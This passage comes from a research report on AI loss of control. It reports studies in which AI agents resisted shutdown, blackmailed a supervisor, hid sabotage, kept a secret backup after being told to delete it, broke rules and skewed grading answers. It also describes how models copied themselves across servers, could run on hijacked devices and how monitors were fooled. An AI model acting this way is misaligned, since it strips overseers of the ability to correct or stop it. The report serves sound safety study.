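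The pressure was fairly mild, though, because these agents could always finish properly or ask a person. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks no model had ever solved. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent has no legitimate way to succeed.

The researchers then tried ten new kinds of task, including refunds and password changes. Every run combined urgency, missing prohibitions and a forbidden tool. Of the 250 runs, 62 per cent ended in a violation, with rates ranging from 30 per cent for the model hy4-preview to 92 per cent for minimax-m2.7. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the prohibitions left in place, they found no violations. They also found none when they tried a summary that kept the prohibitions in four of the tasks, so shortening the history did not by itself cause the violations.

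These last results support only limited conclusions. In the first six tasks, agents that still had their full instructions broke them 9.3 per cent of the time when they had the tool. Even 250 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, which would matter to a company running thousands of tasks a day.

It is also debatable whether the agents were disobeying anyone. In one task, the operator told an agent to prepare to reverse a faulty software update but not to carry out the reversal, and to wait for the person in charge if a check failed. The check failed, and the agent changed the live system. The summary had mentioned that a direct reversal was possible but left out the order to wait. A human contractor with only that summary might have done the same. Some models were more careful than others. In a task about abusive accounts, with the prohibition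 missing, hy4-preview asked for approval, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts.

The experimenters left the rules out on purpose, so the 55 per cent figure does not measure how often ordinary agent software loses a rule. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after a summary dropped their safety instructions. But lost instructions can't explain the whole Hugging Face attack, because at least one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope and then carried on.

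### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research had 13 models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

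Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 per cent when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

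Thorstad does not find the original result surprising, because the models had a task to complete and nothing suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that the experiment involved no significant harm and used a single task, and that mainly one model showed stubborn resistance. The last point is true only when the models were given the extra instructions. Without them, all three of the most capable models usually resisted.

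A team at Google DeepMind used the same set-up to look for the cause of the resistance. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job, and that the resistance vanished once the instructions gave shutdown priority. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when the team told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This result is more telling, because a model that was trying to survive should have resisted harder.

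This fits the idea that training teaches agents to overcome obstacles, and it is evidence against a survival drive in these models. It is less reassuring for emergencies, when an operator may not have time to word an instruction carefully or explain it.

One maths exercise is also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. *ShutdownMod* (2026) extends the testing to seven models, using two sets of standard programming and computer tasks and records of real developers' work with agents. One reason the agents gave for not complying was, again, that the task took priority.

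### Blackmail and sabotage

In a 2025 study, Anthropic put models in charge of tasks at fictional companies and threatened to shut them down or replace them. In the best-known scenario, Claude 4 could work out from e-mails that a supervisor planned to switch it off at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The study tested 16 models in scenarios that, as Uuk and colleagues point out, left harmful action as the only way for a model to preserve its goal. A model could have been treating the scenario as a puzzle or playing a role, and some models reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own survival. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers". An experiment designed to make an impression is a poor guide to how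 often the behaviour occurs, though it can still be sound. Anthropic had seen no such case in real use at the time.

In the follow-up study *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models, because Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on another model, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in 200 runs, but each sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly, without permission.

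Two other transcripts concern stop orders more directly. In a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 warned investors about its user's conduct after he told it to stop taking actions. In another simulation, Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, but it first published a backup of its memory files. When told to remove the backup, it kept a secret copy. Both agents understood the order and worked around it, whereas the maths experiment could not clearly show that an agent had done so.

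Lynch and colleagues picked such transcripts because they were striking. They also adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so Gemini's rate may be high partly because they searched hardest for failures in Gemini. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail about one time in seven.

Gemini's sabotage protected another model rather than Gemini itself. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that models may be copying human loyalty from their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Both explanations are tentative, and both differ from the instrumental argument that an agent avoids shutdown so it can finish its job.

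### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic found in 2025 that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. If this is common, laboratory tests will make models look safer than they are.

Lynch and colleagues cite a more direct check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose to about 7 per cent. Altering a model's internals may have side effects, so this doesn't prove that the model had avoided blackmail because it recognised the test. But it is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a zero score on a well-known test.

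Suspecting a test may not always improve a model's behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to be meaningful. It could also have recognised the test in some of those eight runs without mentioning it.

Many experiments also use models as graders. Lynch and colleagues gave several models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When told that a "no" would be used to train future models out of refusing, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86 per cent of 90 attempts, compared with 17 per cent when told instead that a "yes" would be penalised.

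A stricter definition of following instructions cut the rate from 86 per cent to 7 per cent, though the model then often declined to answer. Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison isn't neutral.

The Missing Boundary results are less exposed to this problem. Fixed rules in the simulation decided whether a violation had occurred, and a model only checked the verdicts. Its judgements matched 94.5 per cent of them in the first 1,200 runs and all of them afterwards. Lynch and colleagues' own counts depend on GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models under test.

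Even with reliable grading, a model's safety ranking can depend heavily on the choice of test. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), about what chance would produce. The benchmarks covered different dangers, including misuse and hidden malicious instructions, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. But a developer can't cite a good score on one as evidence that its model is safe in general.

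### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Some studies covered several properties, so the review included 25 assessments.

| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
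| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting a flawed score | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
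| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to get a result | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

They also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". Like their verdict on reward hacking, this phrase describes the strength of the evidence on these properties and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

Three reviewers rated each assessment as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient on three kinds of validity. Anthropic's 2025 study is an example for self-preservation. Construct validity means that a test measures the intended property, but the blackmail scenario may have measured puzzle-solving or role-play instead. Content validity means that the test covers that whole property, but the scenarios covered only sudden threats, not slower strategies such as gathering resources. External validity means that the result would hold in real use, but the crises were artificial.

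The study was rated weakly plausible because its results pointed towards the property and all three reviewers chose "caution" each time. A single "insufficient" would have made it speculative, and two ratings of "reasonable" would have made it highly plausible.

The scoring depends a good deal on judgement. The reviewers were unanimous on 60 per cent of the ratings, but nearly four-fifths of individual ratings were "caution", which makes agreement easier. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter reviewers would have rated five of the six weakly plausible properties as speculative (all except strategic deception), and that more generous reviewers would have raised agency and strategic deception to highly plausible.

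No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. Better research may not fully overcome this weakness, because the most realistic way to test whether a dangerous system would escape is to give it a real chance to, and no responsible researcher would do that.

### What has changed since mid-2025

The review only covers models up to mid-2025, and its conclusion about situational awareness now looks the most outdated. The strongest study supporting that conclusion found that models failed tests of situational awareness, but in 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro often said that it might be in such a test. The reviewers had already identified this conclusion as the most sensitive to scoring.

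The Missing Boundary experiment adds a route to damage that the review by Uuk and colleagues left out. The review looked only at systems that seek power, but an agent that has lost a prohibition can cause damage while pursuing exactly the task it was given. A low grade for self-preservation does not rule out this kind of damage.

Evidence now also comes from outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into accepting it. The case of the Hugging Face agents is relevant to the reviewers' doubt about whether reward hacking would arise without special conditions. Those agents were in a test, but nobody had designed it to make them cheat, and the servers they broke into were real.

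Anthropic has published one of the few counts of how often such incidents happen. It scanned about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. That is roughly one per 47,000 records, compared with violations in 62 per cent of the hardest Missing Boundary runs. The two figures are compatible because Ying and colleagues set up all of those runs to have the conditions for failure. However, Anthropic's figure may be too low. Its scan missed a set of records, and staff who reviewed them in August found a fourth incident, from January.

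## Could a system that slipped its limits stay out of reach?

When AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026, engineers contained the damage by switching the models off. A system that stayed out of reach would have to keep running while people who knew about it tried to stop it. It would need:

- the model itself, either as a copy of its weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) or through continued access to a copy that someone else runs
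- computers powerful enough to run it
- money, or stolen resources in place of money
- concealment, at least until it is established
- a way to recover when people find and remove part of it
- people or machines to keep the hardware powered and repaired

Some of these abilities can make up for others. For example, a system has less need to hide if it has thousands of copies, and no need to recover if nobody notices it.

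### Copying a model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills involved in staying out of reach. Its 20 kinds of task cover obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. On 11 of these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

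AISI nevertheless judges that models are unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. The tests took place in a sandbox, where possible with AISI's simulations of payment companies and cloud providers. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. A real escape would also require completing every step in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13 per cent of the time, although its chance of succeeding at least once would rise if it could keep trying unnoticed.

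In a more recent experiment, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps in a single run (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They told agents to break into a second computer, copy a model and its agent software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

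| Model | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models, whose developer, Alibaba, has published their weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead, so the 81 per cent figure measures skill at installing a model rather than self-replication. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate falls to 15 per cent if those refusals count as failures.

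For Claude Opus 4, transferring the weights was harder than breaking in. It took control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Claude Opus 4.6 transferred them every time it got in.

The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. The US copy then attacked a machine in Finland, and the copy there attacked one in India. The chain ran for 2 hours 41 minutes without human help before the researchers ended it.

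In separate laboratory tests with the larger Qwen3.5 model, the success rate for replication fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. At 6 per cent, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take about as long, 17 attempts would take 8 to 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for businesses to detect an intrusion. Copies could therefore multiply faster than people removed them, if there were enough targets this easy to attack.

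Suitable servers may be scarce outside the experiment. The researchers gave each target a deliberate weakness, told the agents where to find it, and added none of the defences a company normally would. Each target also had the specialised processors needed to run a model, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

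The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence. The Palisade experiment has since narrowed that gap for copying, but it provides little evidence about persistence because nobody tried to remove the copies.

Being able to replicate also doesn't mean that a model will try to. AISI had found no model trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out what it took to be its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents about plans to make it comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent.

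Despite the rising scores, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that does not delay a release.

### Finding somewhere to run

The usual argument against a lasting escape is that a copied model is useless without a computer to run it. The most capable models need a great deal of specialised hardware, whose owners pay for the electricity and can see who is using it. Sceptics also say such models are too large to move around efficiently, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

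Money is less of an obstacle for small models. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a processor for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. But a customer needs a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. The models tested in the original 2025 study, *RepliBench*, struggled with identity checks, and payments leave records that investigators can follow.

Agents are getting better at this kind of paperwork. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which an agent built an app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one human intervention that proved unnecessary. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work and cut its running costs to a tenth. In a separate case, an agent made up a phone number instead of asking for the right one, and nobody noticed until researchers read the logs afterwards.

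An agent could also pay for access to a commercial model instead of copying weights. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might use about $75 worth of a model's output a day. This would be cheaper than running a large model, but the provider could close the account. Only a few companies run the most capable models, so the agent would then have few other providers to turn to.

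The main reply to the sceptics is that an escaped system might steal computing power and use many small models instead of one large one. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments with cheap, often poorly secured internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

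Running on a device is only one step in replication, though. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the other steps separately but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. Stronger models did complete it, in simplified tests that left out some security barriers. Anthropic stated that no fully autonomous replicator existed, but projected that small models could become able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

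Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the possibility was worth considering given the year's incidents but warned against treating it as a prediction, Geo News reports.

Defenders would have some advantage because they could use the largest models to find and repair weaknesses, while the escaped copies would be limited to small models and slow hardware. However, many owners of cheap devices never update them, so a repair might not reach the machines that need it most. Defenders would also have no central point at which to shut the system down.

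Developers also cannot recall model weights they have openly released. The larger Qwen3.5 model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third machine, which would have slowed its spread, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

### Hiding inside an AI company

AI companies already have the hardware that an escaped system would struggle to obtain. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside such companies, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*.

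In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that more robust deployments would become substantially more plausible in the following months.

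Most of the evidence about motive concerned difficult tasks, where agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

Agents were also much better at engineering than at hiding. They completed some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which a system would need to stay out of reach for long.

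To test concealment, METR had one of its researchers work inside Anthropic and act as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to evade monitors in the same way, because they write out their reasoning on hard tasks, which monitors can read.

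This protection depends on someone reading the reasoning and acting on it in time, which did not happen before the Hugging Face break-in. Once OpenAI's staff investigated, they ended most of the activity quickly, which fits METR's conclusion.

The incidents of 2026 met the requirements for a lasting escape only in part:

| Requirement | Met? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Temporarily | Agents had access to models on their developers' computers. Nobody has reported a copy getting out. |
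| Computing power | Partly | OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. Nobody has reported them running a model there. |
| Money or stolen resources | Partly | Agents used other people's logins, while their developers paid for the computing. |
| Concealment | Temporarily | The July agents went unidentified for days, although they were mainly trying to fool an automated grader. |
| Recovery | Briefly | New agents got back onto the internet after OpenAI rebuilt a server, but staff later stopped the tests. |
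| Upkeep | No | People kept all the machines running. |

Recovery is the most worrying entry, and the absence of a copied model is the most reassuring. As long as the weights exist only on the developer's computers, the developer can end the activity without finding every machine the agents have reached. However, Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents might be impossible to detect or trace, so the absence of a known escape is weaker evidence than it seems that none has happened.

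### Leaving an institution or staying inside it

Bollinger and colleagues describe two ways an AI system might stay beyond control. In one, a power-seeking agent leaves its developer. In their example, it secretly obtains extra computing power, copies its weights to outside servers and pays for more with cryptocurrency. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere.

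The other is an authorised agent that compromises an institution from within. A defence ministry lets an AI system manage supplies, and the system pursues its efficiency targets in ways commanders did not intend. It gives plausible reasons for each decision, and over six months the ministry comes to depend on it. When fighting begins, front-line units are short of supplies, and the ministry cannot quickly go back to its old arrangements.

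The departing agent would need nearly everything on the list of requirements, while the agent inside the ministry would need very little, because the ministry would supply its computers, electricity and repairs. It would have to hide only the extent of its decisions, not its existence, and it might do that without planning to deceive. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that the second route requires only capabilities that already exist, and recommend giving it priority in the near term.

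Their evidence for the second route is limited. They cite an Amazon coding agent that caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting and rebuilding a live system while fixing a routine bug. The incident shows that an authorised agent can do damage, but the outage ended the same day, so it does not show that an institution can become unable to remove an agent. No confirmed case has tested either threat model.

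The two routes can also combine. If the ministry's system began acquiring outside computing power or money, it would become harder to shut down but would also leave more traces. Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed cautioned that those traces are hard to distinguish from ordinary automated traffic.

Upkeep looks like the hardest requirement, since robots cannot yet run power stations or replace processors without people. But an escaped system would need to be independent only of the people trying to stop it. The owner of a hijacked television box would keep paying the electricity bill without knowing that a copy of the system was running on it. A defence ministry that relied on such a system to move its supplies would know about it and could cut the power, but the supplies would stop moving until staff could take over.

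## Could people lose control without any system breaking out?

The defence ministry that could not switch off its supply system without leaving troops short is an example of passive loss of control, in which oversight fades without the system working against anyone. The same thing could happen in an ordinary office. Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent settle small claims and has clerks approve every payment. For six months the agent is nearly always right, and the clerks begin to approve payments without opening the files. The insurer stops replacing clerks who leave and cancels the software they used. Repair garages, the fraud team and the accounts department build their own systems around the agent's output. In the third year someone discovers that the agent has been underpaying one group of customers. By then nobody can process claims without it, so the insurer leaves it on while engineers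 look for the fault.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers usually leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions. But an operator who rarely runs the process gets out of practice and loses track of what it is doing, so they are least prepared when the machine fails.

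In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this irony to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Their position paper draws heavily on research into older kinds of automation, so it explains how oversight of agents could decay but is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

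### When approval becomes a habit

Coding agents provide some of the best measurements, because they ask for permission many times a day and software records the answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests. The high rate alone proves little, since most requests are probably safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

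Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than developers who could lose their own files. The decline during a session is harder to explain this way, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

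People's accounts of their own care are more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would be a sensible way to divide their attention if they did it reliably.

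Some studies give reasons to doubt that people notice problems when they supervise AI agents. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 76 per cent of users said they checked an agent's work, but only 24 per cent noticed the first security warning. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident.

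Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things such as spending money or deleting something. They saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action separately.

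They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They often said yes when the agent asked, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why this group did worse, but being interrupted less often did not improve their judgment.

A request for approval may not give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

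People can still oversee an agent well when they approve fewer of its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may control an agent better than someone who clicks "approve" 200 times.

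### Nine real alerts in 209

An organisation might try to protect its reviewers' attention by showing them only suspicious actions. Suppose the insurer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An alarm flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 1 in 23

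Most alerts are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. At two minutes per alert, the reviewer needs seven hours to check them all. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96 per cent of the time. The chance that any 20 alerts in a row are all false is about 40 per cent, so a reviewer could easily come to believe that alerts don't matter.

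After an incident, managers may want a more sensitive alarm. Suppose a new one catches all 10 harmful actions a day but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, producing 1,009 alerts compared with the old alarm's 209. If the reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the real alerts among 209 but only half of them among 1,009, the reviewer stops about seven harmful actions a day with the old alarm and five with the new one. The recognition rates are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same general point, that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make oversight less safe.

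Reducing false alarms helps more in this example. If the original alarm flagged 1 per cent of harmless actions instead of 2 per cent, the reviewer would get about 109 alerts, and one in 12 would be real.

### When stopping costs more than carrying on

Automated checks can also recreate Bainbridge's problem. When Anthropic's check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user then has to judge an unusually difficult stretch of work after hours without reviewing any.

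Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the knowledge they would need to take over from it. Firms and workers can make this worse before the automation arrives if they stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment".

Once the skills and the old software have gone, switching off a faulty system becomes expensive. An organisation that weighs only its costs will leave the system running as long as:

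cost of stopping > expected harm from leaving it on

Suppose the insurer's agent underpays customers by $50,000 a week and a repair takes four weeks, so leaving it on during the repair would do $200,000 of harm. In the first year, clerks could have taken over for $40,000 in overtime, and stopping the agent would have been the obvious choice. By the third year, stopping it means hiring contractors and leaving garages unpaid, at a cost of $1 million. The fault is no worse and the off switch still works, but the insurer no longer wants to use it. It may be even less willing if customers bear the harm while it bears the cost of stopping.

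A right to intervene does not help much at that point. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt and override them. Hindustan Times reports that draft guidance from the Reserve Bank of India calls for the ability to suspend or deactivate a model, including with a kill switch. But someone who notices the problem in time and can stop the system still needs another way to get the work done, and the insurer's manager has nobody to process the claims.

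Sometimes an agent keeps going even when someone with every right to stop it tells it to stop. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### The pressure to take people out

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of decisions. If AI systems decide faster and better, a firm that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues felt this pressure on a small scale, saying that approving requests "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

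Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use the automated check submit about 25 per cent more code changes than those who don't. That may be because more productive developers adopted it sooner, but a manager who sees the figure will probably still be tempted to adopt the check. In *AI and banking*, S&P Global expects the gap between banks that lead in AI and those that lag to widen within three to five years, though it also warns that banks which abandon their usual financial discipline may struggle.

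Experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that oversight degrades as agents prove useful. But taking a person out of a decision does not always reduce control. If a reviewer stops only one dangerous command in seven, replacing that reviewer with an automated check that stops most of them increases control, as long as somebody can still step in when the check fails. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

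### From one office to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to entire societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people's work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep them fairly content.

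If AI did most of that work, the government would have less reason to care about its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they depend less on taxing them. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran the offices that carried out their decisions.

Obvious remedies could shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that had less need of them. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence politics and culture. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. People might end up comfortable but with little influence or, in a harsher outcome, unable to afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible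 and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

This is an argument about incentives, with little direct evidence that the process is under way. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, to show how much the economy depends on people. A sceptic could reply that the share held steady through many waves of automation. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may replace human thinking across nearly all tasks.

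Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. He finds it implausible that people would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have organised, fought over new technologies and sometimes changed course, and he expects AI to provoke major conflict well before it has displaced everyone.

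The objection weakens the claim that current trends naturally lead to gradual disempowerment. It does not show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička's own list of social forces includes lock-in, which makes a course harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and replied that losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist in the others. The disagreement is largely about whether people would resist early enough, while stopping is still practical.

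### Have the banks taken back control?

People who doubt that humans will gradually lose control point out that organisations often restrict automation after it fails. Boeing limited its flight-control program, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Legal liability can encourage caution before anything fails, since a firm that has to compensate customers for their losses has a reason to prevent them. An organisation can also usually revoke a permission it has granted.

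After the Hugging Face break-in, several American banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, which relies on unnamed sources. The banks restricted what their agents could access, limited how long the agents could work and moved passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. No bank had suffered such an incident.

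Some bank customers use outside AI agents to manage their money. Morgan Stanley has started blocking these agents from its platforms and JPMorgan Chase is restricting them, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Some institutions still let approved services read balances and transactions, but not move money.

This shows that large firms can withdraw access quickly, but it was an easy case. The banks did not depend on their customers' agents, so they lost little by blocking them. Doing so may even have been profitable. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that such agents could move idle cash to accounts elsewhere that pay more interest.

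The banks' own agents are a better test of dependence. All the major US banks use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, and they have restricted these agents but not stopped using them. According to one of the Hindustan Times sources, shutting an agent down can disrupt operations, so banks are now testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. They evidently can't assume that work would continue without the agents, but they still have time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

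## Which warning signs do experts watch for?

Banks are testing their backup processes to find weaknesses before an agent fails. Researchers who study loss of control want the same early notice, but they have no confirmed case of strict loss of control in which to check which signs came first.

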